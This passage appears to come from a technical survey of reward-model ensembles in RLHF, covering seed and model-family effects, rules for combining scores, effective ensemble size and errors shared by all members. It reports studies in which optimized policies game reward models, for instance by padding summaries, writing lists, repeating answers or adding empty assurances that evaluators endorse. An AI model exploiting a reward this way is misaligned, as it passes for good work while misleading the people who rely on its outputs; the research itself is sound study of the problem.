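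The 106,000 figure in particular calls for caution. Each point comes from a single training run with a fixed seed, so a gap that roughly closes might reopen with another seed. The runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and training the whole network might remove a lean faster. Two reward models that come to agree may also both be wrong, because more data could have pulled them towards a preference shared by the people who labelled the comparisons.

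Adding missing data during fine-tuning may sometimes be too late. In one variant of the city experiment, Yang and Park pretrained networks on data with no statement linking a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and the networks learned two separate maps. When Yang and Park supplied the missing statements during fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed questions stayed around 0.11, and all 25 runs remained in the lowest tier. Similarly, if raters have never compared poems with programs and those comparisons are added later, a network that represents the two groups separately might fit them one by one without learning how the groups relate.

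### Seeds and families

The effect of a pretraining seed has no preferred direction, and nobody can predict it from the training recipe. In the T5 experiment, a developer could not have known in advance which reward models would lead a policy to write lists. A family effect, by contrast, has the same direction across runs, and developers can detect it from the base model's probabilities before fine-tuning.

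The 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models are the best evidence that the agency and communion split is a property of the model families. Models of different sizes come from separate training runs, so a difference caused by the random seed would probably not recur in all of them. But models in one family share much of their training text, so the 21 pairings amount to far fewer than 21 independent tests. The families also differ in architecture, vocabulary and training text, and nobody has yet isolated which of these produces the lean towards "freedom".

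Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured both kinds of effect in one experiment, though on language models, not reward models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds each, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as a tendency to choose differently when a question is reworded. Changing the seed altered some biases considerably but the overall pattern only modestly. Models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a grouping fits, grouping by base model scored 0.10, which is a loose fit but better than grouping by fine-tuning data (0.03) or at random (0.01).

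Reward models that differ only in seed have nearly equal held-out accuracy, but changing the base model family can change accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that another base model of similar size could improve on the most common choice by up to 14 percent. Some disagreement between families is therefore due to errors by the weaker model.

An idiosyncratic effect can still become common to many reward models. Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so most developers fine-tune one that someone else has released. Every reward model built on a released model inherits what that model learned in pretraining. According to the same study, half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were built on versions of Llama 3.

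### What survives in the policy

The policy is also a pretrained language model, so pretraining affects the final answers in a second way. Suppose people split evenly between two answers. A reward model that fits these choices gives the answers equal scores, and the best policy under a KL penalty then has the same odds between them as the starting policy. If the starting policy produced one answer nine times as often as the other, so does the optimized policy.

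Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this in practice in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They first trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B to hold political opinions ranging from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each copy on comparisons of survey answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Training on an even mix of opinions left each copy close to where it began, and moving an extreme copy back to neutral required a clear majority of opposing opinions.

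The formula predicts this. To bring odds of nine to one back to even, the reward difference must be λ log 9. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means people must choose the opposing answer 90 percent of the time if λ = 1, and about 55 percent if λ = 0.1. Training the copies to imitate an even mix of answers did remove the existing preference. So more balanced comparisons can correct a reward model's lean without correcting the policy's.

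Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked differences between base models during RLHF. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO. At regular intervals, they asked each policy what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They used the policy's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

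The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, much as in the reward models of Christian and colleagues. Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama under both datasets and both methods. The choice of dataset changed each policy but did not make the two converge. Under PPO, the balance the speaker wants to project between being informative and being kind did converge, ending near 0.7 in all four runs. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1, the fully informative end. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which may explain why they converged on this measure. Because the reward model was the same, the remaining differences must come from the policies' starting points.

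Each run made only one pass over the preference data, so longer training might have narrowed the differences further. A model family's apparent values also depended on the test. Qwen's policies generally gave less weight to kindness than Llama's, but in the token search, the Qwen reward model preferred words of communion more strongly than Gemma's or Llama's.

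## What averaging over several reward models corrects

Reward models trained with different seeds overrate different answers, so a developer can train several and combine their scores. If one of them overrates an answer, the others should give it ordinary scores, and the answer should lose most of its advantage.

### Three premises

The case for an ensemble rests on these premises:

- The members make different errors on the same answer.
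- Their errors average to zero over many members.
- Optimization does not reach the errors that the members have in common.

In the seed experiments, two T5 reward models with different pretraining seeds shared only about three quarters of the variance in their scores, which supports the first premise. The second premise is about the gap between the ensemble's average score and what people actually prefer, so comparing members with one another cannot test it. If the errors averaged to zero, a large ensemble would have almost no shared error, and the third premise would be unnecessary. But most ensembles have about five members that learned from the same comparisons, so their developers also depend on the third premise, which becomes less plausible the harder they optimize.

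### Rules for combining the scores

Eisenstein and colleagues tried combining the members' scores by taking their mean, median, minimum, or mean minus standard deviation. Each member's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Every method except the mean requires aligning these constants first, because differences between them would otherwise affect which answer scores highest.

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt. One model greatly overrates answer A, all five roughly agree on B, and one greatly underrates C.

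| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, −1.0 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.30 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

If the policy writes only A and B, the mean selects A because of one faulty member, while the other three rules select B. If it writes only B and C, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation reject the better answer because one member gives it a low score. The median selects the better answer in both cases, but it would fail if three members made the same mistake.

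Suppose the errors of five reward models are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for every answer. The error of their mean score then has a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the median, about 0.3 for the mean minus the standard deviation and 0.45 for the minimum. The minimum is also lower than the mean on average, but by the same amount for every answer, so this difference doesn't affect which answer is chosen. Under these conditions, using the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation only adds noise. These cautious rules are worth using when the models disagree more about poor answers than about good ones, which may happen once the policy writes answers unlike those in the preference data.

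### The variance of the average error

Let each of J members have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The sum of the errors has J variance terms of σ² and J(J − 1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean's error:

σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The same expression can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. The first term is the variance from the error the models share, which averaging does not reduce. The second is the variance from their individual errors, which shrinks as the ensemble grows.

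If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. With correlated errors, the ensemble does only as well as a smaller number of independent members:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

As Afrin and Shihab note, survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which people from the same place give similar answers. Five members with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent members. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.5 no ensemble can be equivalent to more than two independent members.

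| Correlation of errors | 2 members | 5 members | 20 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

In the earlier best-of-64 example, quality and error both had a variance of 1, and the chosen answer had an average quality of 1.66, compared with 2.34 for a perfect scorer. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the average quality to 2.14. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five models give 1.85, and an unlimited number would give only 1.91. Small ensembles therefore capture most of the available benefit, but that benefit may be small when the errors are correlated.

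In these formulas, ρ is the correlation between the reward models' errors. Two models' scores also correlate because both track quality, so the score correlations of 0.76 and 0.89 from the T5 experiment are not estimates of ρ. They do show how much of the variance is specific to individual models, which is the part that averaging reduces.

### Results with five T5 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues built two kinds of five-member ensemble from their 25 reward models. The members of a pretrain ensemble came from different pretraining seeds, while those of a finetune ensemble shared one pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning seed. The main measure was the win rate, the share of prompts on which the evaluator scored the chosen answer above an answer from the starting policy. This table gives win rates on Reddit summaries for best-of-64, using the mean rule.

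| Parameters | One reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The disagreement between seeds predicts these results quite well. With 3 billion parameters, about 24 percent of the score variance is specific to the individual reward model when the pretraining seeds differ, and about 11 percent when they are the same. Averaging five members removes four fifths of this individual variance. In the bell-curve model, the quality of the chosen answer is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so a pretrain ensemble should improve it by about 11 percent and a finetune ensemble by about 5 percent. A finetune ensemble should therefore deliver about 43 percent of the benefit of a pretrain ensemble. The evaluator's average score was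 0.585 for one reward model, 0.695 for the finetune ensemble and 0.831 for the pretrain ensemble, so the actual figure was 45 percent. The predicted and actual figures were 26 and 23 percent with 770 million parameters, and 25 and 21 percent with 220 million.

The calculation doesn't cover errors that all 25 models share. It also shows why pretraining seeds matter. The models in a finetune ensemble all start from the same pretrained network, so averaging them can't remove the errors that came from it.

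The choice of combining rule made less difference than the choice of seeds. With 3 billion parameters, pretrain ensembles won 90.0 percent of the time with the mean, 89.5 with the mean minus the standard deviation, 88.9 with the median and 88.3 with the minimum. Cautious rules came out slightly ahead only for the smaller models on summaries. On the dialogue task, a single 3-billion-parameter model won 77.9 percent of the time, a finetune ensemble 80.5 percent and a pretrain ensemble 81.6 percent, so varying the pretraining seed helped less than it did on summaries. Both kinds of ensemble also beat single models when the judge was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data. With that judge, pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles on summaries but not on dialogue.

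Reinforcement learning optimizes harder against an ensemble than best-of-64 does. The next table shows the evaluator's average score for summarization policies trained on the mean score of an ensemble of 220-million-parameter reward models. The KL penalty gets weaker from top to bottom.

| λ | One reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.966 | −0.964 | −0.962 |
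| 0.3 | −0.783 | −0.785 | −0.776 |
| 0.1 | −0.397 | −0.389 | −0.366 |
| 0.03 | −0.458 | −0.456 | −0.343 |
| 0.01 | −1.784 | −1.310 | −0.817 |

With a strong penalty the policy barely moves, so the choice of reward model hardly matters. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 made the summaries worse with every kind of ensemble and every combining rule in the published results. The score fell by 1.39 with one reward model, 0.92 with the finetune ensemble and 0.45 with the pretrain ensemble. It fell even with a cautious combining rule, dropping from −0.328 to −0.957 for a pretrain ensemble that used the mean minus the standard deviation. The finetune ensemble with the median ended at −1.939, worse than a single reward model.

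An ensemble lets a developer loosen the penalty further before quality falls. On dialogue, the evaluator's score for a single reward model of this size fell once λ dropped below 0.1, while a pretrain ensemble scored 1.75 at λ = 0.05 and 1.22 at λ = 0.025.

Results were better with larger reward models. At 770 million parameters, summaries continued to improve down to λ = 0.01 with the pretrain ensemble but got slightly worse with the finetune ensemble. At 3 billion parameters, neither ensemble declined, and with the mean rule they scored 2.37 and 2.36, compared with 1.73 for a single model. Pretraining diversity thus made no difference with the mean rule in that comparison, but it helped with the median. These scores probably overstate the quality of the policies with the weakest penalty, which PaLM 2 rated less favourably.

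### A more favourable result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles with a cautious combining rule practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and also eliminate it in reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty.

They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters were trained on those labels. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five members built on the same pretrained Pythia model, which differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. They compared three ways of combining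 the members' scores, using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a weighted variance.

In best-of-12,500 sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules for combining the models' scores improved the final gold score over single models, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimized, but the two more cautious rules didn't. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the score considerably.

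They also recorded how much the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their mean, and by about 20 percent when it optimized a score that penalized variance. The penalty therefore kept the policy closer to answers on which the members agreed. The growth under the mean is direct evidence that individual errors contribute to overoptimization, since training would not move the policy towards disputed answers if those errors did not raise its reward.

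Greater diversity can't account for the better result, because these were all finetune ensembles, the weaker kind in the T5 experiment. Other parts of the design probably do:

- **Labels.** The model that judged the policies had also written the labels, so anything it liked counted as quality. If it favoured long answers, for example, a reward model that learned to favour them was correct. With human labels and a separate judge such as PaLM 2, a mistaken preference for length can appear as an error in every member.
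- **Noise.** Randomly flipped labels have no consistent direction. The members disagreed much more when trained on them, which gave the ensemble more individual error to correct. Human raters may also make systematic mistakes, which would push all members the same way.
- **Optimization.** Most of the reinforcement learning runs lasted 3,000 steps, with a learning rate that started at one fifth of the one Eisenstein and colleagues used for 20,000 steps. A longer run of 10,000 steps remained stable, but it too used a KL penalty, and the two studies measure KL divergence differently. It is therefore hard to say how much less optimization the Pythia policies underwent.

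Coste and colleagues report that performance improved noticeably from three members to four but hardly at all from four to five. The variance formula predicts diminishing returns at any correlation between the members' errors. Even with independent errors, the standard deviation of the mean's error falls from 0.58σ with three members to 0.50σ with four and 0.45σ with five.

A result in their appendix also supports using ensembles. Among the five single reward models in one best-of-n test, the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower loss did. A developer choosing a single reward model couldn't have used validation loss to pick one that wouldn't overoptimize.

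### Cheaper ensembles

Scoring every answer with five reward models takes five times as much compute as scoring it with one, and a pretrain ensemble also requires five pretraining runs. Most later work has therefore looked for ensembles that need less compute by varying only what happens after pretraining.

The ensemble that takes the least compute puts several heads on one shared network. According to *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), sharing the whole network may greatly limit the diversity of the members. *RewardUQ* describes one remedy, a training penalty that pulls each head back towards its own random starting weights. The heads should still agree where the comparisons provide strong evidence. Where there is no evidence, each head keeps its initial prediction, and the spread of those predictions signals that the score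 is uncertain.

LoRA adapters are a middle option, as each ensemble member has its own added weights. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that plain adapter ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and they suspected that the members were too alike. They added a term to the training objective that rewards members for having adapter matrices that point in different directions. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted the members' standard deviation from the score. This reduced overoptimization in tests with policies of 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. But members with different weights can still make the same errors. Also, the model that judged the results on the dialogue task had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward models.

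Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and average their weights, so only one model has to be run for scoring. If the members' weights are close together, a network's score changes almost linearly between them, so the averaged model gives roughly the average of the members' scores. This works only for members that start from the same checkpoint, because networks from different pretraining runs can store the same feature in different weights, and averaging these would garble it. The method therefore cannot use the pretraining diversity that helped most in the T5 experiment.

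*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) extends weight averaging. It copies some layers of one checkpoint eight times, trains the copies to specialize in different inputs, and merges them into one reward model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this generally gave better policies than weight averaging or four-member ensembles using the mean, minimum or variance-penalized rule. Policy quality still fell after its peak, and the reward models were weak. The single-model baseline was right on only 44.6 percent of the helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing, and the ensembles were right on about 55 percent.

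The choice of ensemble method may matter less than the choice of base model. *RewardUQ* compared several ensemble methods and found that model size and the starting checkpoint had the largest effect on accuracy and calibration. It concludes that most earlier studies would have gotten better results by starting from a model already tuned to score answers instead of a generic pretrained one. These measurements don't cover how a policy behaves when it is optimized against each ensemble.

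### When more members approach the ideal

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a mathematical justification for averaging. They suppose that a developer averages the scores of n reward models drawn independently from some training procedure. They also assume that all scores are bounded and that the procedure's expected score for every answer equals the answer's true quality, r*. They prove that, as n grows, the policy that optimizes the n-model average under a KL penalty approaches the quality of the ideal policy, which optimizes r* itself. The expected gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times n^(−1/2).

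The proof has two steps. The first bounds the loss in quality for any reward model by

C · (standard deviation of r*) · (root-mean-square error of the reward model),

where both quantities refer to answers from the starting policy and C depends on λ. The second step applies this to the ensemble. The average of n independent scores that are right on average has a root-mean-square error of σ/√n, so four members halve the bound and a hundred members cut it to a tenth.

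The argument depends mostly on the premise that scores are right on average. Together with independence, this premise makes the errors uncorrelated, which is the ρ = 0 row in the table of effective numbers. Adding members brings the ensemble closer to the procedure's average, whether or not that average is right. If the members share an error c, the average is r* + c, and by the same reasoning the ensemble's policy approaches one that optimizes r* + c.

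Averaging can still give the wrong reward in the list example, where the reward per list item, w, kept whatever value the seed or pretraining gave it. If different seeds produce values scattered evenly around zero, the average over many members is close to 0. That is correct if people don't care about lists, but if they value each item at 0.5, even a thousand members would undervalue a four-item list by about 2 points. Averaging makes the outcome depend less on chance, but the comparisons still provide no evidence for the averaged value.

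Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unbiased reward models, and they leave systematic bias to future work. Retraining on the same preference data doesn't satisfy this assumption by itself.

### How many members an ensemble is really worth

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number of members for panels of reward models that already differed in more than their seeds. Their largest panel in this test had four members: two based on DeBERTa (a small language model from Microsoft), one on Gemma 2B and one on Mistral 7B. The panel scored answers from two language models, with 360 million and 500 million parameters. Afrin and Shihab measured quality with a reward model from the Llama family that was in none of the panels.

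The four members were worth 1.56 independent ones on answers from the first language model and 1.49 on answers from the second. These numbers correspond to error correlations of about 0.52 and 0.56, so even an unlimited number of similarly correlated members would be worth less than two independent ones. Pairs of DeBERTa models did worse, with each pair worth between 1.09 and 1.16 independent models. Afrin and Shihab also cite an audit by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families, acting as judges, were worth about two independent votes.

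Using the Llama reward model to measure quality may have made the effective number look too low. If the Llama model makes a random error on an answer, that error becomes part of every panel member's measured error, which makes the members' errors look correlated. Suppose four members have independent errors with variance 1, and the Llama model has its own independent error with variance 1. Each member's measured error then has variance 2, and any two have a covariance of 1, so their correlation appears to be 0.5. The effective number would appear to be 1.6, when it is actually 4. The effective number can also look too high, because errors that the Llama model shares with the panel don't show up in the measured errors.

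Afrin and Shihab show that two quality measures with independent errors would remove the distortion caused by random noise. But when they compared two reward models as quality measures, the two correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The estimate of 1.5 is therefore rough, though it points in the same direction as the other evidence.

In the same test, when picking the best of 32 answers, the four-member panel improved the accuracy of the chosen answer's score more than it improved the choice itself. Compared with one DeBERTa model, the panel overstated the quality of the chosen answer by 33 percent less for one language model and 46 percent less for the other, but the shortfall from the best available answer shrank by only 10 and 16 percent.

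A second test used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, which avoided the problem of measuring quality. The 360-million-parameter language model made 32 attempts at each problem, five reward models scored the attempts, and Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using the scores to pick one. At least one attempt was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. The plain mean picked a correct attempt for 12 of them. The count was 13 for the minimum, for an uncertainty penalty and for a rule that weights the reward models according to their error correlations. It was 11 for a method that models errors common to the reward models, and 9 for the best single reward model.

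These differences are too small to show that any rule beats the mean. The ensemble did outperform the five single models on average, by 2.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model solved only about 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to find. A harder test of the rules would need a stronger model and other tasks.

Combining models from different families doesn't guarantee that an ensemble's reward will keep tracking correctness during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics problems. Its reward was the average verdict of four language models from different developers, including the Qwen model itself. The average gave a smoother reward than a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept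 rising while accuracy fell.

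## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces error only if its members make different errors. When preference data don't determine the score of a response, the members may still give it a similar wrong score, because they can generalize beyond the data in the same way. A policy optimized against the ensemble can then exploit this shared error much as it would exploit the error of a single reward model.

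### Different values of w, same choice

In the list example, the comparisons provide no evidence about w, the reward per list item. Suppose people don't care about lists as such, so w should be zero, but three reward models finish training with w = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Answer A has quality 2 and no list, and answer B has quality 1 and four list items.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with w = 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
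| Model with w = 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Model with w = 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Minimum | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.35 |

Every rule selects B, the worse answer. The models' scores for B differ by up to 1.6 points, but B scores higher than A whenever w is above 0.25.

The ensemble members disagree more about longer lists, but even cautious ways of combining their scores still favor them. For an answer with quality 1 and k items, the mean score is 1 + 0.5k and the standard deviation is about 0.16k. Each extra item raises the mean minus the standard deviation by about 0.34 and the minimum by 0.3, so a policy optimized against either would keep adding items. The developer would have to subtract more than three standard deviations from the mean to stop this, and a penalty that large would also reject many good answers on which the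 members differ.

Reward models trained with different seeds could plausibly all end up with a positive w. If lists and well-organized writing occur together throughout the pretraining corpus, every network can learn to treat list items as a sign of organization. The reward head then rewards organization, and the seed affects only the size of w.

### Failures that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues searched by hand for features on which the optimized policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the training data. They found five and tracked each one during reinforcement learning against the mean score of a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models.

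| Task and feature | In the training data | After training against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: answers that are lists | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | About 50% |
| Reddit summaries: length | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries: text copied from the post | Preferred summaries copy slightly more | Doubled |
| News summaries: length | Labels for factual consistency only | Fell rapidly |
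| News summaries: share of numbers | Labels for factual consistency only | Fell rapidly |

The longer summaries and the copying exaggerate a slight tendency in the comparisons. Such tendencies are common. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

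Suppose the summaries in the training pairs have 25 to 35 words, and each extra word in this range adds 0.1 points to a summary's value. Beyond 35 words a summary starts to ramble, and each extra word lowers its value by 0.1 points. Three reward models learn that a word adds 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 points. They score a 60-word summary 2.25, 2.50 and 2.75 points above a 35-word one, while its true value is 2.5 points lower. The average error is 5 points, but the standard deviation between the models is only 0.2. More comparisons of summaries in the original range would reduce the disagreement between the models but not their average error.

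Lists are a different case, because the comparisons show no preference for them that the reward models could have exaggerated. If lists make up the same share of preferred and rejected answers, they won as often as they lost in the pairs where only one answer was a list. These pairs are at most 16 percent of the total, and they cover only prompts for which the original model wrote a list. A policy that writes lists for half of all prompts uses them for many prompts where the data contain no comparison involving a list. The reward models had to extrapolate to those prompts, and several did so in the same direction.

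Only three of the five members led policies to write lists so often, and the ensemble followed this majority. If three members had w = 0.7 and the other two had w = 0, the mean would be 0.42 and would select answer B, while the minimum would select answer A. A more cautious rule than the mean might therefore have prevented this failure, but Eisenstein and colleagues tracked lists only for the mean. A cautious rule would have helped less with length, which grew substantially under all five members.

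On news summaries, the reward models may have made no error. Their labels recorded only whether a summary was consistent with its article, so even a perfect scorer of consistency would reward short, vague summaries, which avoid mistakes by leaving out details such as numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led to this same simple strategy, and that this is why ensembles brought only small gains on this task and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

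A similar fault in the criteria developers specify can mislead much stronger evaluators. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a panel of three stronger models, each from a different developer, compared a policy trained on medical questions with the original policy. The model that scored the policy during training was fairly accurate. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the training checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy had gained 1.07 points in completeness and lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. About 90 percent of the checklist's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and very little penalized false or superfluous content, so more evaluators using the same checklist would have made the same choice.

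### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

It would help if a developer could detect a shared error from the scores themselves. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. For a given prompt, write the score that member j gives to answer y as

r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y),

where q is the answer's true quality, b_j is the member's prompt constant and e_j is its error. Take any function h that assigns a number to each answer, and define a second description of the same situation:

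q′(y) = q(y) + h(y)
e′_j(y) = e_j(y) − h(y), for every member j.

Adding up the parts gives

q′(y) + b_j + e′_j(y) = q(y) + h(y) + b_j + e_j(y) − h(y) = r_j(y).

Each member's score for a given answer is the same under both descriptions, and so are the mean, the spread between members and every other statistic of the scores. No calculation on the scores can therefore determine which description is right. But the true quality differs by h between the two descriptions, and so does the ensemble's average error.

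Afrin and Shihab also require h to average zero over the candidate answers, so that the errors continue to average zero. This doesn't change how the answers compare, because shifting h by a constant adds the same amount to the quality of every answer to the prompt.

The three reward models from the list example show what is at stake.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three models | 2, 2, 2 | 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 |
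| Quality if people don't care about lists | 2 | 1 |
| Errors in that case | 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 |
| Quality if people value each item at 0.5 points | 2 | 3 |
| Errors in that case | 0, 0, 0 | −0.8, 0, 0.8 |

The ensemble's scores are identical in both cases, but it selects the worse answer in one and the better answer in the other. Adding members wouldn't help, because the proof holds for any number of members of any kind. A few human judgments would help. If ten people compared A with B, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about seven would choose A in the first case and about three in the second.

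The result depends on allowing any function h. A developer can rule out some functions by assuming something about how shared errors behave. Afrin and Shihab's CARE method, for example, estimates quality and shared errors from scores alone by assuming a particular structure for both. The accuracy of its estimates depends on that assumption, which cannot be fully tested using the scores.

The same algebra explains why low disagreement is poor evidence that an ensemble is right. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. Averaging J members shrinks only the individual part, so the variance of the mean's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement, measured as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean, has an expected value of Var(u) · (J − 1)/J, which does not depend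 on the shared part. An ensemble of five members with a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1 has an expected disagreement of 0.08 and an error variance of 1.02. Another ensemble of five, with no shared error and an individual variance of 1, has ten times the expected disagreement (0.8) but about a fifth of the error variance (0.2).

### Confidence far from the training data

Reward models tend to disagree more about answers unlike any in the preference data, as developers often hope, but their disagreement need not rise as fast as their error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that, in ensembles that approximate engineering simulations, the spread between members is calculated without comparing an input to the training inputs. The spread flags an unfamiliar input only if the members happen to respond differently to it, which developers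 have to check by experiment.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures of their ensembles to underestimated uncertainty far from the training data. They cite earlier work in which ensembles had this weakness but estimated uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model is undecided between two options. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) explains that typical classifiers have this problem because they base their confidence on an input's distance from the decision boundary and ignore its distance from the training data.

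A reward model's decision boundary consists of pairs of answers with equal scores. The three models in the length example add 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 points for each extra word. They give a 37-word summary a 54 to 56 percent chance of beating a 35-word one. Against the same 35-word summary, the chance is 90 to 94 percent for a 60-word summary and above 99.9 percent for a rambling 135-word one. The models are most confident, and their probabilities agree most closely, about the summary least like the training data.

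Neural networks don't always extend a trend in this way. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) compared ensembles with two other ways of estimating uncertainty in networks that predicted a physical quantity, g. When the true value of g was above the range in the training data, every model's predictions leveled off near the top of that range. The ensemble's uncertainty estimate rose with distance from the training data, but far enough away, all three methods underestimated the uncertainty. Leveling off and extending a trend produce opposite errors, and if all members of an ensemble do the same one, they share its error.

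A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples, avoids this problem if the measure of similarity is suitable. When an input resembles none of the examples, the model's uncertainty returns to the wide range it had before seeing any data. For text, the measure must reflect the changes that matter. If a developer measures similarity by meaning, a 60-word summary may count as very similar to a 35-word summary of the same post, and the model's uncertainty would not rise because of the extra length.

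### Shared errors in panels of language models

The members of the T5 ensembles shared an architecture, a corpus and preference data, so it is not very surprising that they made some of the same errors. Later experiments used evaluators with less in common.

One example is the four-model panel in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, whose average verdict kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. Each evaluator estimated the probability that "Yes" was the right reply to the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average of the logarithms of the four probabilities. Averaging logarithms lets a single low probability pull the reward down sharply. If three evaluators give 90 percent and the fourth gives 1 percent, the reward is the same as if all four had given 29 percent. A wrong solution could therefore earn a high reward only if nearly all the evaluators gave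 it a high probability.

With enough training, the policy found wrong solutions that its evaluators endorsed. In a run with a single evaluator, these solutions contained empty assurances that the conclusion was the only logical one, or repeated the final answer many times. Both seem to exploit the evaluator's tendency to agree with whatever a text asserts. Against the four evaluators, the policy produced formulaic reasoning that most of them endorsed. One of the four was the policy itself, which changed during training, so the panel was less varied than it looks.

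In the same study, showing the evaluator the correct answer in 1 percent of the evaluation prompts largely prevented the collapse for a policy that judged itself. Afrin and Shihab's proof would lead us to expect this, because the correct answers add information that the evaluators' judgments lack.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the audit of nine judges that Afrin and Shihab cite. The judges decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error if it disagreed with the majority of them. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed,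 they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

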